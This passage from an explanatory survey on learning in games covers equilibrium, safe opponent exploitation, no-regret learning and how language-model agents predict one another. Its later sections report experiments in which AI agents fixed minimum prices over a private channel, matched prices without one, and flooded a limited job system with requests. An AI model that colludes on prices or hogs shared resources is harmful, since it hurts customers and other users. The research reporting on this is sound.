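Foster and Young's proof depends on players who randomise only when they are exactly indifferent. If players instead randomise as in smoothed fictitious play, a small difference in payoffs no longer determines their choice. Norman reports that in 2015 Noguchi used this kind of approximate optimisation to construct priors that lead to approximate equilibrium in any finite game with randomly perturbed payoffs.

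Foster and Young proposed a learning method that also doesn't use Bayes' rule. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent's policy and plays an approximate best response to it. The player frequently tests this hypothesis against the opponent's recent actions and adopts a new one if the test fails. This would have helped the player who kept losing at matching pennies because it was certain that its opponent was tossing a coin. A fair coin lands tails 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so a test would soon have rejected that hypothesis. Hart and Mas-Colell note that play under this method is close to equilibrium most of the time but keeps leaving it, which is why the method doesn't contradict their theorem.

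Players can also reach an equilibrium without predicting anything. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can follow uncoupled rules that are certain to reach a pure equilibrium, if the game has one. The 2003 theorem, by contrast, assumed that learning involves no randomness and no memory.

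A rule of this kind can be very simple. A player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and its action was a best response to the other player's, and otherwise chooses at random. Two stag hunters who follow this rule choose at random until they have both hunted stag, or both hunted hare, two days in a row. This takes ten days on average, and half the time they settle on hare, the worse equilibrium. The search is slower in larger games, taking about 10,000 rounds when two players have ten actions each and there is only one equilibrium.

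### Priors that contain the agents themselves

The replies above relax the requirements on what players learn or how well they optimise. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) instead constructs a set of policies that contains its own best responses. The set includes every policy an ordinary computer program can follow and the policies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole set.

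The policies in this set are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what other programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. For example, a question might be whether a program outputs heads with probability above one half. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly one half.

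The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox in matching pennies. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other will play heads with probability above one half, and best responds to the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer about one player, the other would act on it and make one of the answers false. The oracle is consistent only if it answers both questions at random, with yes and no equally likely. Each player then plays heads half the time, as in the equilibrium.

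By Nachbar's theorem, this set must fail one of his three requirements. Players can learn to predict its members, and it contains best responses and all the relabelled variants, so it must lack a non-random version of at least one policy that randomises. This is because a program can't detect when the oracle's answer is random, so it has no general way to remove the randomness.

The construction is theoretical, since no ordinary program can work as an exact reflective oracle, though programs can approximate one. Leike and colleagues also show that a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good results when the agents don't know the game itself, because a Bayesian agent may never try the actions it needs to learn about. They show that agents converge to an approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts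 on it for a while.

A reflective oracle doesn't solve equilibrium selection. Suppose each stag hunter asks the oracle whether the other will hunt stag with probability above 0.75, and hunts stag only if the answer is yes. An oracle that answers yes to both is right, and so is one that answers no to both. The choice of oracle therefore determines the equilibrium before the hunters start to learn.

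*Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as another possible solution. Infra-Bayesianism allows an agent's hypotheses to be partial models, rather than requiring each one to be complete.

Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, question a different assumption, shared by all the theorems above, that a player treats its own choice as separate from the world it is predicting. Their embedded agents have beliefs about a world that includes themselves, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. If such an agent thinks its partner may be running a similar program, its own choice is evidence about what the partner will choose.

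In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on opponent shaping, suppose an agent thinks there is a probability r that its partner will make the same choice it does. Cooperating then earns 2r − 3 on average and defecting earns −2r, so the agent cooperates if r is above 0.75. An agent that treats its partner's choice as independent of its own always defects in a single-round game.

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, roughly a state in which each agent acts optimally given beliefs of this kind and its observations agree with those beliefs. Such an equilibrium allows cooperation that isn't possible in a Nash equilibrium, but doesn't guarantee it. If two agents cooperate because they think their choices are linked, they never see what would happen if one of them defected. If they instead think their choices are independent, they defect, and they also see nothing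 that contradicts their belief.

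## What a wrong conjecture costs, how errors grow, and how to hedge

If rational learners can fail to predict one another, an agent often has to act on a conjecture that is at least slightly wrong. For a single decision, a simple bound limits how much payoff the agent can lose as a result.

Suppose the agent's conjecture gives probabilities q to the others' actions, and the true probabilities are p. Their total variation distance, δ, is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. If the agent's highest and lowest payoffs differ by R, using q instead of p changes the expected payoff of any action by at most δR. At worst, the conjecture overrates the action the agent chooses by δR and underrates the best action by δR, so the agent loses at most 2δR.

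A wrong conjecture can reduce a player's expected payoff by twice the error in the predicted probability times the payoff range. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, suppose the player who wants to match thinks heads and tails are equally likely and picks tails, but the opponent plays heads with probability 0.55. Tails earns −0.1 on average, while heads would have earned 0.1. The loss is therefore 0.2, or 2 × 0.05 × 2.

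### The partner has no such protection

In the stag hunt, suppose a hunter believes that her partner hunts stag with probability 0.74, but the true probability is 0.76. The bound limits her loss to 0.16. She hunts hare and earns 3, while hunting stag would have earned her 3.04 on average, so her expected loss is 0.04.

Her partner loses 76 times as much as she does. On the days he hunts stag, he earns 0 instead of 4, so his average falls from 3.76 to 0.72. If he learns from experience, he will soon give up on stag too, and then neither of them can earn more than 3.

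Banerjee and Peng prove in *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning* that a small change in an agent's own policy has only a small effect on its payoff if the others' policies stay the same. This bound doesn't cover the partner, because a tiny change in a conjecture can switch the best response from always hunting stag to always hunting hare, which is a large change in policy.

Randomising makes the jump smaller. Under the exponential rule from smoothed fictitious play with τ = 0.1, the hunter would choose stag with probability 0.60 if she put the chance of her partner hunting stag at 0.76, and with probability 0.40 if she put it at 0.74. Mistaking 0.76 for 0.74 would then lower her partner's average payoff on the days he hunts stag from 2.4 to 1.6. But she would also hunt hare 40% of the time when her belief was correct.

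### Errors over a long episode

In a longer game, an early error can make later predictions wrong as well. Suppose the agent knows the rules of the game, and its conjecture about the others' next actions is off by at most δ after every possible history. After t rounds, the predicted probabilities of the histories can be off by tδ, so the expected payoff in round t can be off by tδR. Adding this up over H rounds gives δRH(H + 1)/2. The agent may again overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one, so it can lose up to

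δRH(H + 1).

With one round this is 2δR, as before. With δ = 0.01 and 10 rounds, the bound is 11% of the largest possible difference in total payoff. With 100 rounds it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The error can grow almost this fast if mistakes have permanent effects. Suppose a hunter must decide at the start of a season whether to spend it in the forest hunting stag or in the fields hunting hare. She thinks her partner will hunt stag every day, but each day there is a 1% chance that he gives up for good. Over 10 days, she overestimates her earnings in the forest by about 2 points, and the forest is still the right choice. Over 100 days, she overestimates them by 149 points. She expects 400 points but gets 251 on average, less than the 300 she would have earned in the fields.

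If she could leave the forest once her partner stopped, she would lose only 3 points on the day he stopped. Checking the conjecture against events and replanning therefore keeps errors from building up, as long as early mistakes can be reversed.

The calculation rests on the optimistic assumption that δ stays small after every history. A learned model is usually least accurate in situations that are rare in its training data, and one wrong prediction can lead the agent into such a situation.

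### When everyone corrects the same error

Errors can also grow from one agent to the next. In the best-known example, Theocharis showed in 1960 that a market can become unstable if it has too many firms. Puu (2006) notes in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem* that Tord Palander had found the same result about 20 years earlier.

The duopoly with conjectured reactions extends to n firms, with the price still 12 minus total output and production still free. Each firm expects the others to repeat last period's output, so if they produced S in total, its best response is to produce 6 − S/2. In equilibrium, each firm produces 12/(n + 1).

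Now suppose every firm produces slightly more than its equilibrium output, by an amount e. Each sees that the others' total is (n − 1)e too high and cuts its own output to (n − 1)e/2 below the equilibrium. The shared error is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 every period.

| Firms | Equilibrium output | Error multiplied by | Output of each firm in successive periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.1, 3.95, 4.03, 3.99 |
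| 3 | 3 | −1 | 3.1, 2.9, 3.1, 2.9 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 1.2, 3.6, 0, 6, 0, 6 |

Each firm's adjustment would be right if the others didn't adjust too. When five firms adjust together, the resulting error is twice the original. Differences between firms, however, halve every period, regardless of the number of firms.

The growth stops only because output can't be negative. Puu shows that when four or more firms all stay in business, the market ends in a cycle where they all stop producing every second period. In the example with five firms, nobody earns anything, because the firms either produce nothing or produce so much that the price is zero.

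The firms could notice this cycle and expect each other to repeat what they did two periods ago. But then all five produce 6 in the period when they would have produced nothing, and the cycle becomes 0, 6, 6, 0. If they learn that pattern, the cycle's length doubles again. In general, if outputs repeat every T periods and every firm best responds to the outputs of T periods ago, each is also best responding to the current outputs, so the market is already at equilibrium.

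Rational expectations can hold in such markets, although Puu concludes that they are untenable. If every firm computed the equilibrium and expected the others to produce their equilibrium quantities, they would all be right. Puu's argument shows only that firms can't learn to predict a cycle that they all then respond to.

The firms can also restore stability by reacting less. Suppose each moves its expectation only a fraction θ of the way towards the latest observation. If all their expectations of the others' total output are too high by e, each firm produces e/2 too little, and the others' total is (n − 1)e/2 too low. The next expectation is then off by

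(1 − θ)e − θ(n − 1)e/2 = [1 − θ(n + 1)/2] e.

This error shrinks if θ is below 4/(n + 1), which *A linear oligopoly model with adaptive expectations* proves is the exact condition for stability. Five firms need θ below 0.67, and 99 firms need it below 0.04. Fictitious play eventually meets the condition for any number of firms, because it gives each new observation less weight than the last. But a firm with θ = 0.04 takes 17 periods to correct half its error after a real change in the others' behaviour.

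People seem to damp their responses too. In a laboratory market with four firms, Huck and colleagues found that average output approached the equilibrium, though it kept fluctuating. The subjects' choices most closely matched a mixture of best responding and imitating the previous period's average.

### Best responding to a model that may be wrong

Damping makes an agent slower to change its conjecture. The agent can also limit how much it relies on the conjecture when choosing its policy. Most methods for doing this come from two-player zero-sum games, where an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium has an expected payoff of at least a fixed amount, the value of the game, against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is how far its expected payoff falls below that value against the worst possible opponent.

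*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything. It then finds an equilibrium of this modified game and plays its own part. The resulting policy is an equilibrium policy of the original game when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

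For example, suppose an agent's model says that its opponent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

| Weight p on the model | Agent's policy | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each action 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible gain for a third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than a restricted Nash response. Any policy that did would also do better in the modified game, where the opponent's free part already exploits the agent as much as possible.

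They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. They first modelled several poker programs by counting their actions, typically over 5 million hands, and computed best responses to those models. The table shows the results of responding to a weak program called A80, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750.

| Policy | Against A80 | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
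|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A80 | 1,048 | −148 | −557 |
| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 293 | 46 | −29 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | 41 | 56 | 0 |

The near-equilibrium policy had the best average of the three, so the restricted response is worthwhile only if the agent has some idea whom it is facing. Johanson and colleagues therefore gave an agent four restricted responses, each to a different program, and let it choose among them based on its results. This agent won more than the near-equilibrium policy did against two programs that hadn't been used to build any of the models. An agent that chose among four ordinary best responses did poorly against both.

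### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response with p above zero can still lose more than an equilibrium policy would. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as an attempt to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to exploit an opponent's apparent behaviour in repeated games while limiting the loss if the prediction is wrong. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) describes the rule. The agent starts with an equilibrium policy and tracks how far its expected earnings exceed the value of the game. It may then switch to a policy that responds better to how the opponent seems to play, as long as its expected loss can't exceed this surplus.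 *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) summarises the rule as risking at most the profit from the opponent's mistakes.

The rule never lets the agent exploit anyone in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium policy earns 0 even against an opponent who always plays rock, so the agent never has gains to risk. If the opponent also had a fourth action that lost 1 to every other action, and used it once, the rule would let the agent play paper with certainty in the next round. If the opponent then played scissors, the agent would lose the 1 it had gained and its total would return to 0.

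The guarantee is harder to achieve in large games because nobody can compute an exact equilibrium to start from. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that even policies not designed to exploit anyone may be exploitable because computation is limited, and base their definition of safety on this. They also warn that existing methods are often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive opponents.

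### Checking the policy instead of the model

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine a restricted response with a safety check that doesn't depend on the opponent model. Their agent allows itself a fixed budget of exploitability and repeats four steps:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations and puts a confidence interval around each frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them.
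2. It treats a frequency as a mistake only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency. The model then uses the end of the interval closest to equilibrium, so it tends to understate the mistake.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
4. It calculates exactly how much the worst opponent could win from each candidate policy, and plays only a policy that stays within the budget.

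If the model is wrong, the agent may miss a profit, but step 4 still limits its expected loss. Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc poker against 24 opponents for 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. In the last fifth of the hands, it gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand. A more cautious method that waited for proof of profit before fully exploiting a mistake gained 0.034. An agent that used the same model but flipped a coin between a best response and the equilibrium policy gained 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

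Li and Huang also tested the agent against opponents that adapt. One made obvious mistakes until the agent began to exploit them, then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 per hand to it, while a version with no budget lost 1.25.

Because the agent is cautious, it gains much less than a perfectly informed exploiter, which would have gained 1.169 per hand against the original 24 opponents. Small mistakes spread over many situations are especially hard to confirm. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent needs around 1,000 observations to confirm the difference. Of 12 opponents with such mistakes, the agent had begun to exploit one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. The exact check in step 4 also limits the method to games small enough to search completely.

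Neural networks can adapt without this check, but then there is no guarantee. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a network to exploit poker opponents while staying close to equilibrium play. It gained against 8 of 12 opponents and lost only slightly to an equilibrium player. But it lost heavily to an opponent that called too often, apparently because it kept bluffing even though that opponent rarely folded. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) judges that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

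### Doing without a model

No-regret learning avoids the need for an opponent model altogether. After n rounds, an agent's regret per round is

(1/n) × (total payoff of the best single action − the agent's total payoff),

where the best single action is the one that would have earned most against what the others actually did. A no-regret algorithm makes this approach zero or less, whatever the others do.

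Fictitious play doesn't achieve this. The two players who keep swapping actions and never match earn nothing, although sticking to either action would have earned each of them about half the prize. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that any rule that doesn't randomise can fail this badly, because an opponent who knows the rule can make each choice fail.

The standard solution is exponential weights. If U(a) is the total that action a would have earned so far, h is the highest possible payoff and the lowest is 0, the agent chooses a with probability proportional to

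(1 + ε)^(U(a)/h).

This is smoothed fictitious play with totals instead of averages, so the noise shrinks as evidence accumulates. With k actions and a suitable ε, the expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / n). In the stag hunt, this bound is about 0.67 after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 10,000.

Low regret doesn't imply a good equilibrium. If both hunters hunt hare every day, both have zero regret, because hunting stag alone would have earned nothing. Regret doesn't measure how the partner would have reacted to a different choice. Two hunters who start with equal weights and learn slowly will almost certainly end up hunting hare, because hare is risk-dominant.

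Low regret doesn't guarantee that play converges either. Banerjee and Peng designed a no-regret algorithm that also converges to equilibrium in some games, including Shapley's, but each agent must know its own equilibrium strategy in advance. The agent raises an action's probability faster when that probability is below its equilibrium level, and this difference in speed shrinks over time.

### How to exploit a no-regret learner

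An opponent who knows the algorithm can still manipulate many no-regret learners. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) calls an algorithm mean-based if, roughly, it rarely chooses an action whose past payoffs are clearly worse than another's. Exponential weights and online gradient descent are both mean-based, and a strategic opponent can exploit such a learner's long memory.

| Payoffs to learner and optimizer | Optimizer plays U | Optimizer plays D |
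|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Learner plays B | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Learner plays C | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, the most it could earn by committing to one mixed policy while the learner best responded. Suppose it instead plays U for 500 rounds and then D for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on A, whose total payoff reaches 50, while B's falls to −500. After the switch, A's total drops below zero after 50 rounds, and the learner moves to C. B is the best response to D, but its total doesn't get back to zero until the last round. The learner therefore plays C for about 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns about 0.9 per round over the whole game.

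The learner's regret is zero, because it earned about 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. But if it had played B whenever it played C, it would have earned 450 more. Swap regret measures how much more the learner could have earned by replacing every use of one action with another.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that if a learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, no optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that against any learner without this property, an optimizer can earn more than that in some game. Hartline describes a method for converting any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

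Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) prove in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* that no other algorithm does at least as well as such algorithms against every optimizer and strictly better against some. Exponential weights lacks this property in some games. Such algorithms are still not necessarily best against every opponent, and the paper cites games where both players benefit if the learner can be manipulated.

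### Why playing safe can mean hunting hare

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy is safe and every equilibrium has the same value. Neither is true in the stag hunt, where a hunter can guarantee herself 3 by hunting hare, but hunting stag, her part of the better equilibrium, guarantees her nothing. AWESOME's fallback to a precomputed equilibrium is therefore only as safe as the equilibrium its programmer chose. Damer and Gini note that in some games, the most an agent can guarantee itself is less than it would earn at any equilibrium.

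A restricted Nash response doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose the hunter's model predicts that her partner always hunts hare, and she gives that prediction a weight of p. If p is 0.25 or less, the modified game still has both a stag equilibrium and a hare equilibrium, so she needs another way to choose between them.

In the stag hunt with a guarantee of 3, a hunter who follows Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule always hunts hare, even if her partner hunts stag every day and she predicts this perfectly. Hunting hare earns exactly 3 whatever the partner does, so she never earns anything above the guarantee that she could risk on stag.

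In the textbook's version of the game, a hare hunter is guaranteed only 2, so she gains 1 above that each day her partner hunts stag. After two days, she has gained enough to risk hunting stag herself. But if both hunters follow the rule and start with hare, neither ever gains enough to try stag.

A no-regret learner can follow a partner who switches to stag first. If it uses exponential weights, though, it is as slow as a fictitious play learner to switch after a long run of hare. Because the learner has only two actions, low regret also means low swap regret, so a strategic partner can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. In the stag hunt, that value is 4, which the partner gets by leading the learner to the better equilibrium.

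Damer and Gini's method lets an agent lead by assuming that the opponent follows the prediction with probability w and otherwise best responds to the agent's policy. The agent maximises its expected payoff under this assumption while keeping its worst-case payoff within an allowance r of the most it could guarantee. Suppose a hunter predicts that her partner will hunt hare, but sets w to 0.2. If she hunts stag, she expects her partner to join her with probability 0.8, so her expected payoff is 3.2.

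To act on this, she needs an allowance that lets her risk at least 2.25 of her guaranteed 3 points, because her partner's best response is stag only if she hunts stag at least 75% of the time. With a smaller allowance, she hunts hare.

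## Language-model agents predicting one another

An agent built on a large language model starts a game with expectations about its partner, because in pretraining the model learned to predict huge amounts of human writing, some of it about how people bargain, share and compete. An agent that learns the stag hunt by fictitious play or Q-learning starts with little or no idea of what its partner will do. The language model's prompt contains the rules of the game and the record of play, and the model writes its next action as text. Its weights usually stay fixed during play, so it can learn about a partner only from the prompt. The sequence models that Weis and colleagues trained also adapted within a game, but only after practising that game many thousands of times.

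Pretraining seems to capture a good deal about people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour in cooperation games without being given descriptions of individual people to imitate. But average behaviour is easier to predict than one particular partner, and in most of the experiments below the partner is another language model, often a copy of the same one with the same expectations.

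### Predicting a partner and using the prediction

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues asked a model for its predictions as well as its choices. OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played two-action games lasting ten rounds. In one, Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

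People often solve this problem by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options, starting with the one that gives GPT-4 more points. GPT-4 kept choosing that option and matched the program only every other round. If matching gives GPT-4 10 points on that option and 7 on the other, it would earn 50 points over ten rounds this way, compared with 85 if it alternated with the program.

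GPT-4 could predict the program's pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it for the program's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onward. When they had it predict as an outside observer of the game, it was right from round 3. When they asked it to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it started to alternate in round 6.

This rules out an inability to predict as the explanation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 made the right prediction during the original games and ignored it. In those games it had to answer with a single token, which left no room for written reasoning, so it may not have made a prediction until asked. Current models often reason at length before acting, and may predict their partner without being asked.

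In the prisoner's dilemma, better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to more cooperation. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and cooperated from then on. When researchers told it in advance what this partner would do, it defected in every round, which is the best response. But it resumed cooperating in round 3 when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

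Li and Shirado (2025) found that models trained to reason cooperated less in such games, and that groups with more of these models earned less. They attribute this to the models putting individual rationality first. The study measured choices and payoffs, so it provides no evidence that the models predicted each other badly.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a test of how well newer models judge their peers. A model makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The reports overlap, so the model can identify the liar from contradictions, but nobody warns it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lying rate increased, the accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The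 test scored only the decisions, so a low score could mean either that a model didn't identify the liar or that it did and still relied on the false reports.

### What copies of a model have in common

Two copies of a model can coordinate without any history if they have the same habits. Suppose they must choose the same label and can't communicate. If the model chooses label a with probability p(a), and the copies choose independently, they match with probability

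Σ p(a)².

Such a habit is useful only if it is strong. In the lever game, for example, two copies of a language model might both tend to pull the first of the nine levers worth 1. If each pulls it with probability q, they earn about q² on average, which exceeds the 0.9 from Other-Play only if q is above roughly 0.95.

Anthropic saw a weaker tendency to make the same choice when 30 agents running on the same model began building a game together. Eighteen of them named their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, "mvp-game-loop". That is a lot of agreement given how many names were possible, but the chance that two of these agents picked at random both chose that name is only 35%.

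In this case, the agents would have been better off choosing different names. Shared habits are a disadvantage whenever agents need to do different things. Two copies that choose independently between two labels, with the same probabilities, choose different labels at most half the time. If they choose deterministically from identical prompts, they always choose the same one. They need something to tell them apart, such as a name, a role or a different history. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike than in its experiments, because their contexts will differ and they will presumably run on different models.

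In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic measured only the outcome, so we can't tell whether each agent wrongly expected the others to hold back. An agent that correctly expected a flood of requests might still have joined in, because a single agent that held back would probably have got nothing. The outcome is equally ambiguous in an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, all adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time, because an agent that expects the others to defect does best by defecting too.

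Similar behaviour can also keep prices high. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so undercutting the others by a penny wins all the sales. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Those without a direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

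Whether undercutting pays depends on how the other sellers will react. If eight sellers charge the same price, one that undercuts the rest earns about as much in that round as it would in eight rounds of sharing the market. If it expects the others to cut their prices to cost from the next round on, undercutting pays only if fewer than eight rounds are left, including the current one. This expectation could be true, since sellers see each other's prices and can respond in the next round, whereas the belief that kept the price high in the duopoly with conjectured reactions was false. Anthropic reports the prices and some of the messages, but not what the agents expected after a price cut. It also doesn't compare groups of copies with groups of different models, so we can't tell how much the agents' similarity contributed.

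Agents can also arrange their work so that they rarely need to predict each other. In 12-hour projects with 10 to 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

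### Agreement without a reward

A group of language models can settle on a common choice even when no agent gains from agreeing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. At each step, they picked one agent, showed it the current choices of all the others, and asked it to choose again. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, a report on the version published in *Science Advances*, adds that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree or follow the majority.

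No choice affects anyone's payoff, so every combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium, and equilibrium theory gives no reason to expect agreement. But in groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo all made the same choice by the end of every simulation, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached full agreement.

Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for nearly every model, the probability of an agent choosing the first option was close to

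P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the group favours the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent then chooses that option with probability 0.60, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3.75, the probability is 0.82, and the majority grows quickly.

This formula is the same as smoothed fictitious play in a game with a payoff of 1 for matching a random member of the group, if the noise τ is 1/(2β) and the current shares replace the counts of past actions. The agents therefore behaved as if matching were rewarded, although it wasn't. They may have learned to conform from human writing, but the study measured only choices, so it doesn't show why they conformed or whether they predicted anything.

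β must be higher still for the whole group to agree. Even when all agents have made the same choice, each agent that updates switches away with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters at any time is below one if β is above (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also falls as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

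*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit comes from agents misreading long lists of choices. In its tests, agents always followed a 75% to 25% majority, however long the list, but had more trouble detecting a narrow majority as the list grew. If this is right, giving agents the totals instead of a list should let much larger groups agree. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, and attribute the decline to the social setting and the prompt.

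### An agent for each user, or one for everyone

When different people each have their own agent, the agents may have conflicting goals as well as different information. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of this kind with a single coordinator that served every user. They used four simulated environments:

- Researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs that was too small for all of them.
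- Programmers wanted to merge their changes into shared code before a deadline, but there wasn't enough time to test every change.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving other patients.
- Groups of people placed a shared food order or made a joint booking.

The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could communicate. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient was booked in time and the displaced patient was rebooked.

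| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

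A coordinator sees every user's request, can weigh the requests against each other, and has no other agents to predict. The gap between coordinator and team therefore doesn't measure how badly the agents predicted each other. Paliskara and colleagues didn't ask the agents for predictions, and their follow-up tests point to several other causes of the gap.

In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in its context only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. The researchers reran failed episodes and blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of these episodes, compared with 46% in unchanged reruns.

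In the clinic, agents often failed to act on facts they had. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, the acting agent had every relevant fact in 57% of the cases that Opus 5 teams failed. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. Opus 5 teams also did better when their agents couldn't message each other but could still read shared patient notes (81.0% against 69.5%).

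The code-merging results look more like a problem of equilibrium selection. The agents needed a common view of whose changes should go first, but the more valuable of any two changes a team merged went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. When every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a team leader announced which change to drop, teams achieved 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a leader if the agents knew the priorities. With a shared order, each agent knows both what to do and what to expect from the others, so the test can't show which of these mattered.

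In teams with a shared budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Each agent may have been waiting for another to act, but the data don't show what the agents expected. Adding a leader improved the Claude teams' results at every team size.

### When both sides know how far the other can go

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found that more information about the other side often makes trade less efficient, even though it should make that side easier to predict. In their double auctions, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The highest bid is paired with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Trading stops at the first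 pair that fails this test.

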